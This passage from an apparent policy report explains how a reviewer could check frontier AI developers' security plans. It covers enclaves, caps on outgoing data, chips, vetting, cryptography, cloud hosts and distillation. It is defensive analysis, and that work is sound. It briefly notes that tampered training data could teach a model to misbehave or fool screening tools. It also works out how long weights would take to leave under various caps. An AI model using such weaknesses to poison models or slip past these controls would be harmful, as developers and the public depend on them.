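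That makes SL4 expensive to demand, but SL3 is still inadequate against states. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing exclusions it could have left vague. But its policy is voluntary, so it could lower the required security level whenever that level became inconvenient, and a licence applicant should not be able to do the same.

### Why test results come too late

The SL5 Task Force is working on how AI developers could reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, and wants them to be able to activate it within six months. Even that goal depends on developers having already done the slow work on their data halls, chips and staff.

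At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows about 2.4 times in six months. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a similar interval, so a developer that began the switch only after testing might finish it around the time anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills. Its own weights would have been exposed during the months when they were most valuable.

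Suppose the invented applicant trains for four months, tests for one and then needs six more to reach the required level. Its finished weights would sit behind weaker defences for seven months. If a state made six independent attempts to steal them during those months, and SL3 stopped each with 80% probability, the chance of losing the weights would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. These figures are invented, and SL3 might do better or worse, but the schedule would still leave the weights behind weaker defences for seven months.

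The reviewer could let the applicant begin under SL3 and finish the work for SL4 during the first days of the run, while checkpoints are still worth little. This would give the applicant little extra time. At a steady pace, it would complete a tenth of the planned computation in about 12 days. That is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 60% of what GPT-4 took, though newer algorithms would make the result a considerably better model. Anthropic's own pause of at least six weeks might be long enough to finish security work already under way, but hardly to rebuild a leased hall.

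The reviewer should therefore settle the slow parts of SL4 before training starts. The invented applicant would need the host's permission to alter the hall, firm delivery dates for the hardware, and vetted staff. Measures that take only days, such as cutting the number of people with access or lowering the limit on outgoing data, could wait for the first test results if the applicant had already shown that the measures work.

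## Checking a security plan for a training facility, part by part

Before training starts, the reviewer has to decide from the applicant's plan whether the proposed facility would keep thieves out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public model of such a plan. It is a preliminary draft, which the SL5 Task Force published in March as version 0.1. Security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies contributed. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5 and probably still will when AI begins to automate AI research.

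The draft covers only measures that take a long time to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and supplements a large US government catalogue of security controls. An applicant could therefore follow the whole draft and still neglect something ordinary, like software updates. The draft also goes beyond the SL4 required of the invented applicant, but the reviewer can still use its headings as a checklist. Under each heading, the applicant should name a person responsible for the control, a date by which it will work, a test it could fail, and a fallback if it does.

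### Network isolation

The draft keeps every system that can reach protected material on an air-gapped network, one with no outside connections. The network may cover several buildings, including offices in other cities, if encrypted links join them. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a fault in one product does not expose it.

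An air gap protects against intruders who would otherwise attack remotely from another country. It fails if somebody overlooks a cable, and the cables most likely to be overlooked are those that have nothing to do with AI. Cooling, power and fire suppression have their own control systems, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate these when sites share them. In the invented applicant's leased hall, the host runs these systems. The reviewer should worry if a network diagram shows only the applicant's computers.

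### Weight enclaves and the limit on outgoing data

The draft puts systems that need the weights to train the model, run it or study its inner workings in weight enclaves inside the isolated network. Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there. Researchers cannot write code interactively inside an enclave, which many would find a serious nuisance. Quick experiments, including those that AI models write and run, take place on confined machines elsewhere on the network. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

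The enclave's last defence is a hardware cap on how fast data can leave, which is meant to work even if every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed. The time a theft takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the rate. The invented applicant's 2 terabytes are 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which would take about 27 minutes to steal at 10 gigabits a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

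A thief would probably compress the file first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size and often reduces the model's quality only slightly. The last column of the table shows how much legitimate traffic would fit through the same connection, assuming 32 bits per token of plain text.

| Outgoing limit | Full 2 terabytes | Compressed to a quarter | Text the model could send out |
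|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 310 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 31,000 tokens a second |
| 63 kilobits a second | 8 years | 2 years | 2,000 tokens a second |

Thiergart and colleagues want each organisation to set its own limit, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. An applicant that offers 1 megabit a second and says a theft would take 185 days has used the wrong column. The correct figure is 46 days, and a state could easily wait that long. If the reviewer wants a theft to take two years, by which time the model should be out of date, the limit has to be about 63 kilobits a second. That would carry about 40 answers at once at 50 tokens a second each, which might be enough for a research team but not for a public chatbot.

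The draft acknowledges that the cap relies on the model being much larger than the output people need from it, and calls for other controls where it isn't. An applicant can save capacity by removing the model's written reasoning from answers before they leave the enclave, or by summarising results inside it.

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. A thief who used only a tenth of a 1-megabit-per-second connection, to hide among normal traffic, would need 15 months to send the compressed file. But if a facility had ten connections, each limited to 1 megabit per second, a thief using all of their capacity could send the same file in under five days. The reviewer should therefore ask for the total limit across all exits and the names of those who can change it, since an intruder with an administrator's password could raise any limit that the administrator can change in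 software.

There is a good deal the cap cannot stop:

- An insider can carry the weights out on a drive that fits in a pocket.
- Algorithmic secrets are small. Five megabytes of code would leave in 40 seconds at 1 megabit a second.
- Distillation needs only the model's answers, which are supposed to leave.
- An attacker who wants to sabotage the model needs to get data in, not out.

The cap also makes it hard for a developer to train one model at several sites. The sites must keep exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model itself, and a single exchange of 2 terabytes would take half a year at 1 megabit a second. Under the draft, staff would instead carry anything above the limit on encrypted drives. The draft gives one speculative example, in which sites exchange training updates by drive once a day, and says that training across distant sites may prove infeasible.

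The hypothetical applicant trains in one hall and avoids this burden until it wants to run the finished model elsewhere. Each delivery by drive would then create a portable copy of the weights, so the plan should record who carries the drive, who holds the key and how staff confirm they have erased the drive.

### The building and the chips

The draft's rules for buildings borrow from those for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an enclosure without gaps. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and wireless devices are banned. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. The enclosure must be shielded to keep in stray electromagnetic signals. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must cut signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.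 Where protected material is kept in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

For a leased hall, a plan that promises shielding without the host's written consent is only a statement of hope.

Certification is a weaker point. In government, an outside authority accredits such rooms. The draft gives the job to the company's own chief security officer or site manager, and it lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. An international reviewer should not accept it, because the person who signs works for the company that wants the licence.

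The chip requirements are harder still to meet. An AI chip's host computer can usually read much of the data the chip is processing, so an intruder who controls the host can take the weights. The draft requires the chip to block this access itself, encrypt what it sends to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. The chip should also use hardware attestation to prove to outsiders its identity and what software it is running.

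Current products do only part of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a secure area of the host's main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial security claims exclude physical attacks. Current chips also don't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a forbidden one. Researchers have proposed having the chip check the order of operations, or allowing only fixed, pre-verified bundles of operations. The draft describes both approaches as promising.

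Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society which security work mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. The ranking suggests that an applicant cannot simply buy these protections today. Some of the paper's authors sell security services, but not chips, to AI companies.

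New security features have to be designed into a chip years before it is delivered. The hypothetical applicant will therefore train on chips with known security gaps, and a credible plan would list each gap and the safeguard that compensates for it, such as sealed racks or a rule against working alone. The reviewer should be suspicious if the applicant promises "confidential computing" without specifying which attacks the chosen chip withstands.

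### Staff, suppliers and incoming data

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one American officials complete for a security clearance. The top two levels also require interviews with the employee and their referees. The company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and they must do so in pairs. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be at that level.

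A private company can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's links to a foreign service, so Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. They also ask how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard, and whether monitoring on this scale is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

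If the applicant's own government helps by vetting staff, an international reviewer faces a difficulty, because other states may reasonably suspect that some of those staff report to that government. This suspicion would do little harm to a licence meant to stop theft by third countries, but it would undermine a treaty that bars the developer's own government from obtaining an undeclared copy.

The reviewer should check that the plan for staff gives the number of people at each level, including the host's technicians, and explains what happens to those whose checks are incomplete. Vetting is slow compared with training schedules, so if the plan doesn't cover temporary access, unvetted people will probably have it.

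Supply chain controls are meant to catch parts that someone altered before delivery. The applicant keeps a list of its direct suppliers, passes its security requirements down to their subcontractors, and inspects critical parts for tampering, using X-rays if necessary. It also tests a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. A plan that covers only direct suppliers leaves out the companies that made the components.

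Unusually, the draft treats training data as another supply that an enemy might tamper with. Outside text or code could teach a model to misbehave, or could deceive the AI tools a company uses to check its software. All outside data therefore stays in a physically separate area until automated screening clears it, and people examine what the screening flags.

Nobody knows how to do this screening reliably. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available measures are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and leave open whether good enough detection is possible. They still require the waiting area and investment in research. They also want a record of which detector version screened which data, so staff can repeat the check when the tools improve. An applicant that keeps such a record deserves more trust than one that claims to have solved the problem.

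For the invented applicant, credible entries might look like the following. Training is to start on 1 September 2027.

| Part | Owner | Ready by | Test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Head of infrastructure | 1 May | Outsiders trace every cable and try to reach the internet from inside | Postpone training |
| Enclave and outgoing limit | Head of security | 1 June | Staff send out 1 gigabyte of dummy data, which should take over two hours at 1 megabit a second | Disconnect the line and use drives |
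| Building | Host's site manager and applicant's head of security | 1 April | An outside laboratory measures the shielding, and guards answer unannounced alarms | Shielded racks and extra guards |
| Chips | Head of hardware | 1 June | Engineers try to read a sample chip's protected memory from the host computer | Sealed racks and no lone access |
| Staff | Head of personnel security | 1 July | An auditor compares the door and login records with the vetting files | Escorts, and no access to weights |
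| Suppliers and data | Head of procurement | 1 June | Staff plant marked parts and files to see whether the checks catch them | Quarantine, and use data already cleared |

### Plans that rely on encryption

Much of this depends on cryptography. Encryption protects the links between buildings, the drives that couriers carry and the data that passes between chips, and digital signatures control which code may run. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their separate tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in certain encryption methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, so even products that implement the methods correctly have them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that the US government's newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. They have not named the algorithms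 and are withholding their methods.

Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the matter. Prince advises assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Most computers use these two families of algorithms to agree on secret keys and check signatures.

The March draft standard predates the announcement. It calls for encryption devices that have passed a US government test of how well they are built, but not for post-quantum algorithms. Using two devices from different suppliers guards against one supplier's mistakes, but the second device adds little if both use the same weak algorithm to agree on their keys. An applicant could therefore meet the draft standard with algorithms whose security now looks doubtful.

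The National Security Agency, in the advisory Tsai quotes, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Suppose the invented applicant sends its weights over a long link in October 2027 and changes the encryption in December. The change would not protect the October transfer from anyone who had recorded it. A copy that becomes readable ten years later would be worth little, but nobody can promise the old encryption will hold that long, because somebody may already have a way to break it. The applicant therefore has to replace the encryption before the first transfer.

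Signatures could be harder to fix. Under the draft, chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which they check using keys built into the hardware. Neither company has said whether the weaknesses extend to the signature method. If they do, an attacker might forge the manufacturer's signature on malicious firmware, and the applicant might have to replace the chips because it could not update them. The applicant should at least ask its chip supplier which signature method the hardware uses and whether it can be changed.

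Newer algorithms can have weaknesses too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) therefore treats the ability to replace an algorithm quickly as the real measure of readiness. A credible plan would list every use of encryption with its algorithm and replacement date, and the applicant would demonstrate a replacement before training. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish their own move to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, so the reviewer could fairly expect an applicant whose run starts that September to meet the same schedule.

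Thiergart and colleagues were already unsure in March whether any long-distance link could withstand an attack by a capable state, even with several encryption devices in series. Until that is clearer, the invented applicant should keep its weights in one hall and send nothing containing them over a long-distance link. The cap on outgoing data and the walls do not depend on the mathematics behind encryption. An international reviewer would also have to make these decisions with less information than the US government has, because the companies reported the details to that government.

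### How regulators approve security plans

Mitch and colleagues propose a sequence of steps for an American regulator of AI security. A developer registers its model and assesses itself, and the regulator assigns the model to a tier according to the computation used in training. In the upper two tiers, the developer also studies its own vulnerabilities and submits a security plan. The regulator reviews and approves the plan, inspects the site, and then conducts ongoing audits. The invented applicant's run uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it would fall in the top tier, which begins at 10^26 and requires developers to defend against nation-states. An international reviewer would have to add a rule that training cannot begin until the plan is approved.

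No government has tried this sequence, but other programmes show where it could fail. It starts with the developer's own figures, much as the Pentagon once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that the contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place, and some let users log in with only a password. The proposal would also take its basic requirements from federal technical standards for AI security that did not exist when Mitch and colleagues wrote.

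The American chemical security programme, run by the cybersecurity agency CISA, has a longer record. Facilities reported which dangerous chemicals they held, and CISA told them whether they were high-risk and, if so, which of four tiers they were in. High-risk facilities then submitted a vulnerability assessment and a site security plan. Before final approval, inspectors visited to verify that the plan's content was, in CISA's words, "accurate and complete". A facility with a deficient plan had to correct it by a set date. Once its plan was approved, a facility received a letter and faced regular inspections.

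This order is sensible, and the visit before approval is worth copying, but for years the programme approved plans very slowly. By November 2013, six years after the regulations were issued, officials had inspected and approved only 362 plans, about 8% of the regulated facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility* (2014). GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, estimated in 2013 that clearing the queue of roughly 3,120 plans would take another seven to nine years. Specialists had been reviewing the parts of each plan one after another, which caused bottlenecks, until the programme had teams review them at the same time.

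By April 2015 about 900 plans remained, and GAO expected them to take nine to 12 months. GAO also found that officials had not verified the data behind their risk judgments and had no documented procedure for dealing with a facility that broke its approved plan.

A reviewer of frontier training runs is unlikely to have thousands of plans to check, but it would need specialists in buildings, chips, networks and personnel, who are scarce. They should review each plan together because its parts affect one another. For example, a weakness in the chips may be tolerable if the building is secure and nobody works alone.

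A company needs a licence to run an American nuclear power plant, and to get one it must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a physical security plan. The plan must show how the company would defeat the "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers it should expect. Mitch and colleagues note that the commission can modify, suspend or revoke the licence of an operator that fails to meet its requirements. For AI, RAND's classes of attacker could serve as the design basis threat.

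After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the design basis threat more demanding and had to review new security plans for every nuclear plant within months. The operators knew what kind of plan would be approved and wrote theirs to match. GAO told Congress in 2004 that the commission had mainly reviewed paperwork, and that many plans followed a template and lacked important details of the site.

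An AI applicant could do the same by copying a public draft standard. Reviewers can best guard against this by asking for facts that a template cannot supply, such as the host's signed consent to alter the hall, the number of technicians still waiting for vetting, and how long a gigabyte of dummy data took to leave.

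## Protecting algorithmic secrets as well as weights

The main defences for weights rely on the weights being a large file that can stay in one room, whereas algorithmic secrets are small and scattered. A cap on outgoing data would barely delay a page describing a training method, and a researcher could explain the method in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that one method can exist in code, documents and people's heads at the same time, and a thief needs only one of these. Even a very valuable method can be easy to steal. The main idea behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can also infer parts of a model's design from its answers and its speed.

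More people usually need to know a method than need access to the weights. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If 20 people know it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If 200 people know it, the chance is about 87%. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it shows why RAND treats compartments, which are groups of secrets that only a listed set of people may see, as the main defence.

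### The insight security levels

RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* in July 2026, after consulting 20 experts. It lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them taken from RAND's report on weights, and uses the same nine categories as that report. The six new ones are drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, learning them from former employees, watching or listening from outside a building, hiding recording devices inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks information. Most of these would be impractical for stealing terabytes of weights, but they can capture short secrets quickly. RAND cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers tried to capture sensitive information by sight alone. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

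The report sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each ISL includes the measures from the ISLs below it, as well as RAND's measures for protecting weights at the SL with the same number.

| Level | Main additions | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on laptops and servers; internal test models stay off the public internet | Almost nothing |
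| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, approved messaging channels, procedures for leavers, sharing only with teams that need to know | They no longer see every team's work by default |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, access rules that software enforces, background checks, monitoring of staff behaviour | They need permission to see another team's methods and cannot use personal devices or removable drives |
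| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access to the most sensitive methods, air-gapped production networks, searches at exits | They need clearance for some papers and foreign trips, and can work remotely only from approved fixed locations |
| ISL5 | Isolated and shielded buildings, government clearance or an equivalent, separate suppliers for each compartment | They do all sensitive work on site, stay within one top compartment and may have to live nearby |

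The levels describe the protection that a particular secret would probably need against a particular class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each developer to decide which secrets deserve that protection. This suits a company planning its own budget, but an applicant for a licence could truthfully claim ISL4 after classifying almost nothing as secret. The reviewer would therefore first have to agree with the applicant on a list of protected methods, perhaps identified by codeword and general subject.

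The licence should also spell out the controls it requires, because RAND's report doesn't always assign a control to the same level. Its overview puts access lists for compartments at ISL2, for example, while its detailed appendix puts them at ISL3.

### What the levels cost in research, hiring and collaboration

RAND illustrates the burden on research with a fictional company. A researcher who selects training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the recipe team's leader sends a summary instead. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a sanitised summary, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and the summary carries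 a hidden mark that would identify the recipient if it leaked. At ISL5, the researcher does not know who works on the recipe, and the answer arrives on a drive that two people hand over at a designated place.

RAND does not estimate how long each exchange would take, but a question that once took minutes to answer could easily take days. The summary may also leave out a detail that would have given the researcher a new idea.

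Hiring gets harder too. At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive secrets must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. At ISL5, RAND suggests limiting access to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff or governments. Under that rule, a developer would lose many of its foreign researchers, and an international reviewer would find most of its inspectors barred from the secrets they were meant to check on.

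Most of the experts from intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the cost. Only one of the 20 experts was listed under AI research, so the people who would have to work under these rules had little say in them. Still, RAND is probably right that ISL3 is tolerable, since security-conscious defence contractors already maintain similar measures.

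### What a reviewer can check

Most ISL3 controls operate in the applicant's own offices and software, so the invented applicant could introduce them without asking its host. The reviewer could pick a compartment and compare its list of authorised people with the accounts that can open its files and the log of who has opened them. Any account missing from the list has access that nobody approved. The reviewer could also check how long the accounts of people who left in the past year stayed active after they left, and whether the company recovered their devices. To check the device rules, the reviewer could ask an employee to connect a personal drive and see what happens.

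The applicant should also test its internal AI assistants, because an assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a secret to a user who is not authorized to see it. The applicant could plant a document describing an invented method, then ask the assistant about it from an account without access to the document.

A theft at Google shows what such records might reveal. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded a Chinese AI company. Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.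 The files covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. The chip designs among them are not algorithmic insights under RAND's definition, but methods built into the training software could be.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret counts stand (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The United States imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four related Chinese entities on 19 October.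 Ding is appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should worry a reviewer more than a brilliant operation would, because the uploads still spanned almost a year. ISL3 includes software that looks for sensitive files leaving the company. This is the right kind of control for such a theft, provided the software also monitors personal accounts on the company's own cloud service.

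No inspection can establish what people remember. RAND notes that former employees may not realise that something they know is a company secret. Confidentiality agreements and exit interviews can remind them of their duties, but a researcher who joins a competitor still knows which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone can save the competitor months. The reviewer can at least ask how many people have had access to a complete method and set a limit on that number. Dividing the method into compartments helps because someone who has seen only part of it can take only that part to a new job.

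### Whether secrets need the same level as weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an organisation might reasonably combine SL4 for weights with ISL2 for algorithmic secrets if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The hypothetical applicant, which has been asked for SL4, would probably favour this combination.

One argument for securing algorithmic secrets as strongly as weights is that defences that stop only criminals would miss the most important attackers. A stolen method is worth little to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to train a large model, and the thieves who have those are mostly states and big companies. Criminals matter too, since they could sell what they steal.

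Stolen methods could also undermine the approval rule, because a thief who used them to train an equally strong model with less computation might stay below the approval threshold.

However, stolen weights work at once, while a stolen method takes months of further work to use and may lose its value if somebody else discovers it first. SL4 for weights mostly affects one hall and the people who enter it, but ISL4 for every secret would burden nearly everyone who does research, and it still could not stop a former employee from talking. Secrecy also keeps useful methods from outside researchers. For example, researchers published the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, which made models more useful and better at following people's intentions. If its inventors had kept it secret, safety researchers elsewhere would have had to do without it. RAND takes no position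 on which methods developers should share.

ISL2 seems too low for a frontier developer, because RAND designed it to defend against opportunistic outsiders, whereas a single disloyal researcher can take a whole method. ISL4 for everything seems too high. A licence could require ISL3 for all unpublished methods and ISL4 for a short list of methods, such as the complete recipe for the approved run and any technique that mainly improves dangerous abilities. The list should contain only methods that the licence also forbids the applicant to publish, since guarding a method from spies achieves little if the applicant may soon publish it.

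RAND's own analysis suggests an objection to the short list. A small trick can turn out to be very valuable, so developers may not be able to rely on protecting a few obvious secrets. Some important methods would therefore have only ISL3 protection when a state tried to steal them. This is a real weakness, but protecting every small trick at ISL4 would require intelligence-agency security for the whole research staff.

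### Distillation

Even perfect protection for weights and secrets would not prevent a rival from distilling a model, because distillation requires only the answers that paying customers receive. Developers also legitimately distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Ten days after the advisory, Martindale's *US frontier AI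 companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

American developers had made similar accusations in February. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. These companies compete with the ones they accuse, but they also hold the account records.

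It is less clear how much the distillers gained. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), a White House memorandum from April said that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals. The memorandum also said that distillation lets the copier strip out safety protections, so even a weaker copy could be dangerous.

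The enclave's cap on outgoing data would hardly slow this down. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 64 gigabytes, roughly 3% of the size of the invented applicant's weights. Sending them at 1 megabit a second would take six days, and a public service would need a far higher limit.

A licence could instead require the applicant to verify its customers, look for groups of accounts that work together and withhold the model's written reasoning, which is probably the most useful part for a rival to imitate. These measures would not stop a rival from buying other customers' conversations, which Martindale describes as harder to prevent. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, so the reviewer could leave these conditions until the applicant wants to release the model.

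## Dividing security duties between the developer and the cloud host

The hypothetical applicant rents its data hall, so other people control much of what it promises in its security plan. Many frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also train on machines that belong to cloud companies. The host runs the building, employs the guards and technicians, buys the machines and installs their firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine and runs its parts. If several customers share the machines, the host also runs the software that keeps the customers separate. An applicant could therefore vet and monitor its own staff perfectly and still lose its weights to one of the host's technicians.

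### What cloud contracts leave open

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under the "shared-responsibility model". The host secures the buildings, the hardware and the software underneath the customer's systems. The customer secures what it puts on top, including its data and programs, and decides who may log in. The boundary depends on the service. A customer that rents bare machines must update the operating system itself, while the host does this for a customer that buys a ready-made database.

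Dividing security duties with a cloud host suits most businesses, because a large host is better at guarding buildings than they are. For model weights, it leaves some serious gaps. The contract gives each company tasks, but neither company promises that the weights won't be stolen. Suppose a machine in the data center goes offline for 20 minutes. The applicant's records show a fault, and the host's show a technician making a routine repair. Each record looks innocent until someone compares the two and notices that the technician opened the rack ten minutes before the fault.

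Customers often encrypt their data so that the host can't read it. This works for stored files if the customer keeps the keys, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. Commercial protections for that stage don't cover physical attacks, and the host always has physical access to the chips.

The host's audit reports may not help the reviewer much either, because they usually describe a service that thousands of customers use and may include little about one particular data hall. If the host leases the building, the guards may work for a third company that has no contract with the applicant.

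### Who does what in the invented applicant's hall

A security plan can close some of these gaps by assigning every control to a company and specifying the proof that company must supply. For the invented applicant, the division might look like this:

| Control | Responsible | Evidence from the applicant | Evidence from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site access | Host | Signed list of everyone it allows into the hall | Door records and camera footage for dates the reviewer picks |
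| Hardware sourcing | Host | Results of its own tests on a sample of chips | Purchase and delivery records for each machine, by serial number |
| Firmware | Both | List of approved versions, and hardware attestation reports showing what the chips run | Record of every update and who installed it |
| Keys | Applicant | Demonstration that the host's administrators cannot retrieve a test key | List of host systems that handle keys, even briefly |
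| Network exits | Both | Measured outgoing rate, using dummy data | Map of every cable, including those for cooling, power and remote maintenance |
| Logs | Both | Login records, and proof that it compares them with the host's | Door, repair and administrator records, sent to the applicant as they are made |
| Staff vetting | Each for its own people | Vetting status of everyone with access | The same for technicians, guards and subcontractors |
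| Incident response | Both, led by the applicant | Results of a joint exercise | Proof that it can isolate the hall within an agreed time |

Duties are most likely to be missed in the rows marked "both", so each of those rows needs one named person with the final say. When firmware needs an urgent fix, for instance, the host will want to install it in all its data centres that night, while the applicant will want to test it first. Waiting leaves the flaw open, but a hasty update could introduce an attacker's code. The two companies should agree in advance on who decides and how long the other company has to object.

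The host should send its records out immediately because an insider there might alter them later. It will probably resist sending some of them, since records from a shared building can reveal things about its other customers. A hall with its own entrance and technicians reduces this problem.

### Inheriting controls from an approved host

The host doesn't have to prove everything again for each new applicant. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, lets customers inherit controls. A federal agency that builds a system on an approved service labels each control in its security plan as the provider's, its own or shared. It relies on the existing assessment for the provider's controls, such as physical security, but still has to show that it has done its part for the shared ones. For example, the provider may offer two-factor login, but the agency has to turn it on.

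This kind of approval is easy to overrate. FedRAMP is replacing its levels with classes A to D, which, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult, reflect the scope and depth of the material a provider submits for assessment, not how good its security is overall.

A reviewer of training runs could approve a hall once and let later applicants rely on that approval. This would save work because a few large hosts serve many developers. The approval should apply only to the hall that inspectors saw, expire after a fixed period, and specify the attackers it covers. The invented applicant could rely on it for the host's door records and fire protection, but approval at SL3 would not show that the hall has the shielding SL4 requires. An error in the approval would also affect every developer that rents the hall.

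### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

In November 2025, Anthropic's use of outside hosts led to a public argument over whether the company was meeting its own security standard. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the case against Anthropic in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against several groups, including "corporate espionage teams". Habryka inferred from the regions where customers could use Claude that its weights sat in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. He thought that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a competent team of its staff, with almost unlimited physical access to the machines, could extract the weights without much difficulty. On his argument, Anthropic would be breaking its promise even if nobody attempted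 a theft.

Habryka did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. The post's discussion thread includes a guess that there is about a 6% chance that any of the three hosts would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. Habryka compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment, without exception, but could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 revision, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", dealt with the objection. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. Karnofsky counted people at partner companies with authorised access as insiders, citing a definition from CISA, and doubted that the hosts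 had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

Habryka answered that nobody outside Anthropic read "insider" that way. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers had assumed 50 to 100. If each person had a hypothetical 1 in 10,000 chance of helping a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one would help is under 1% for 75 people and about 22% for 2,500.

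Karnofsky then explained that "sophisticated insiders" was meant to cover only people with authorised access to the weights, although the policy's wording covered anyone with access to systems that process them. On Karnofsky's reading, the promise of protection covers threats from a host's technician who can touch the machines but has no permission to use the weights. Karnofsky believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, but noted that others at the company were responsible for that judgment.

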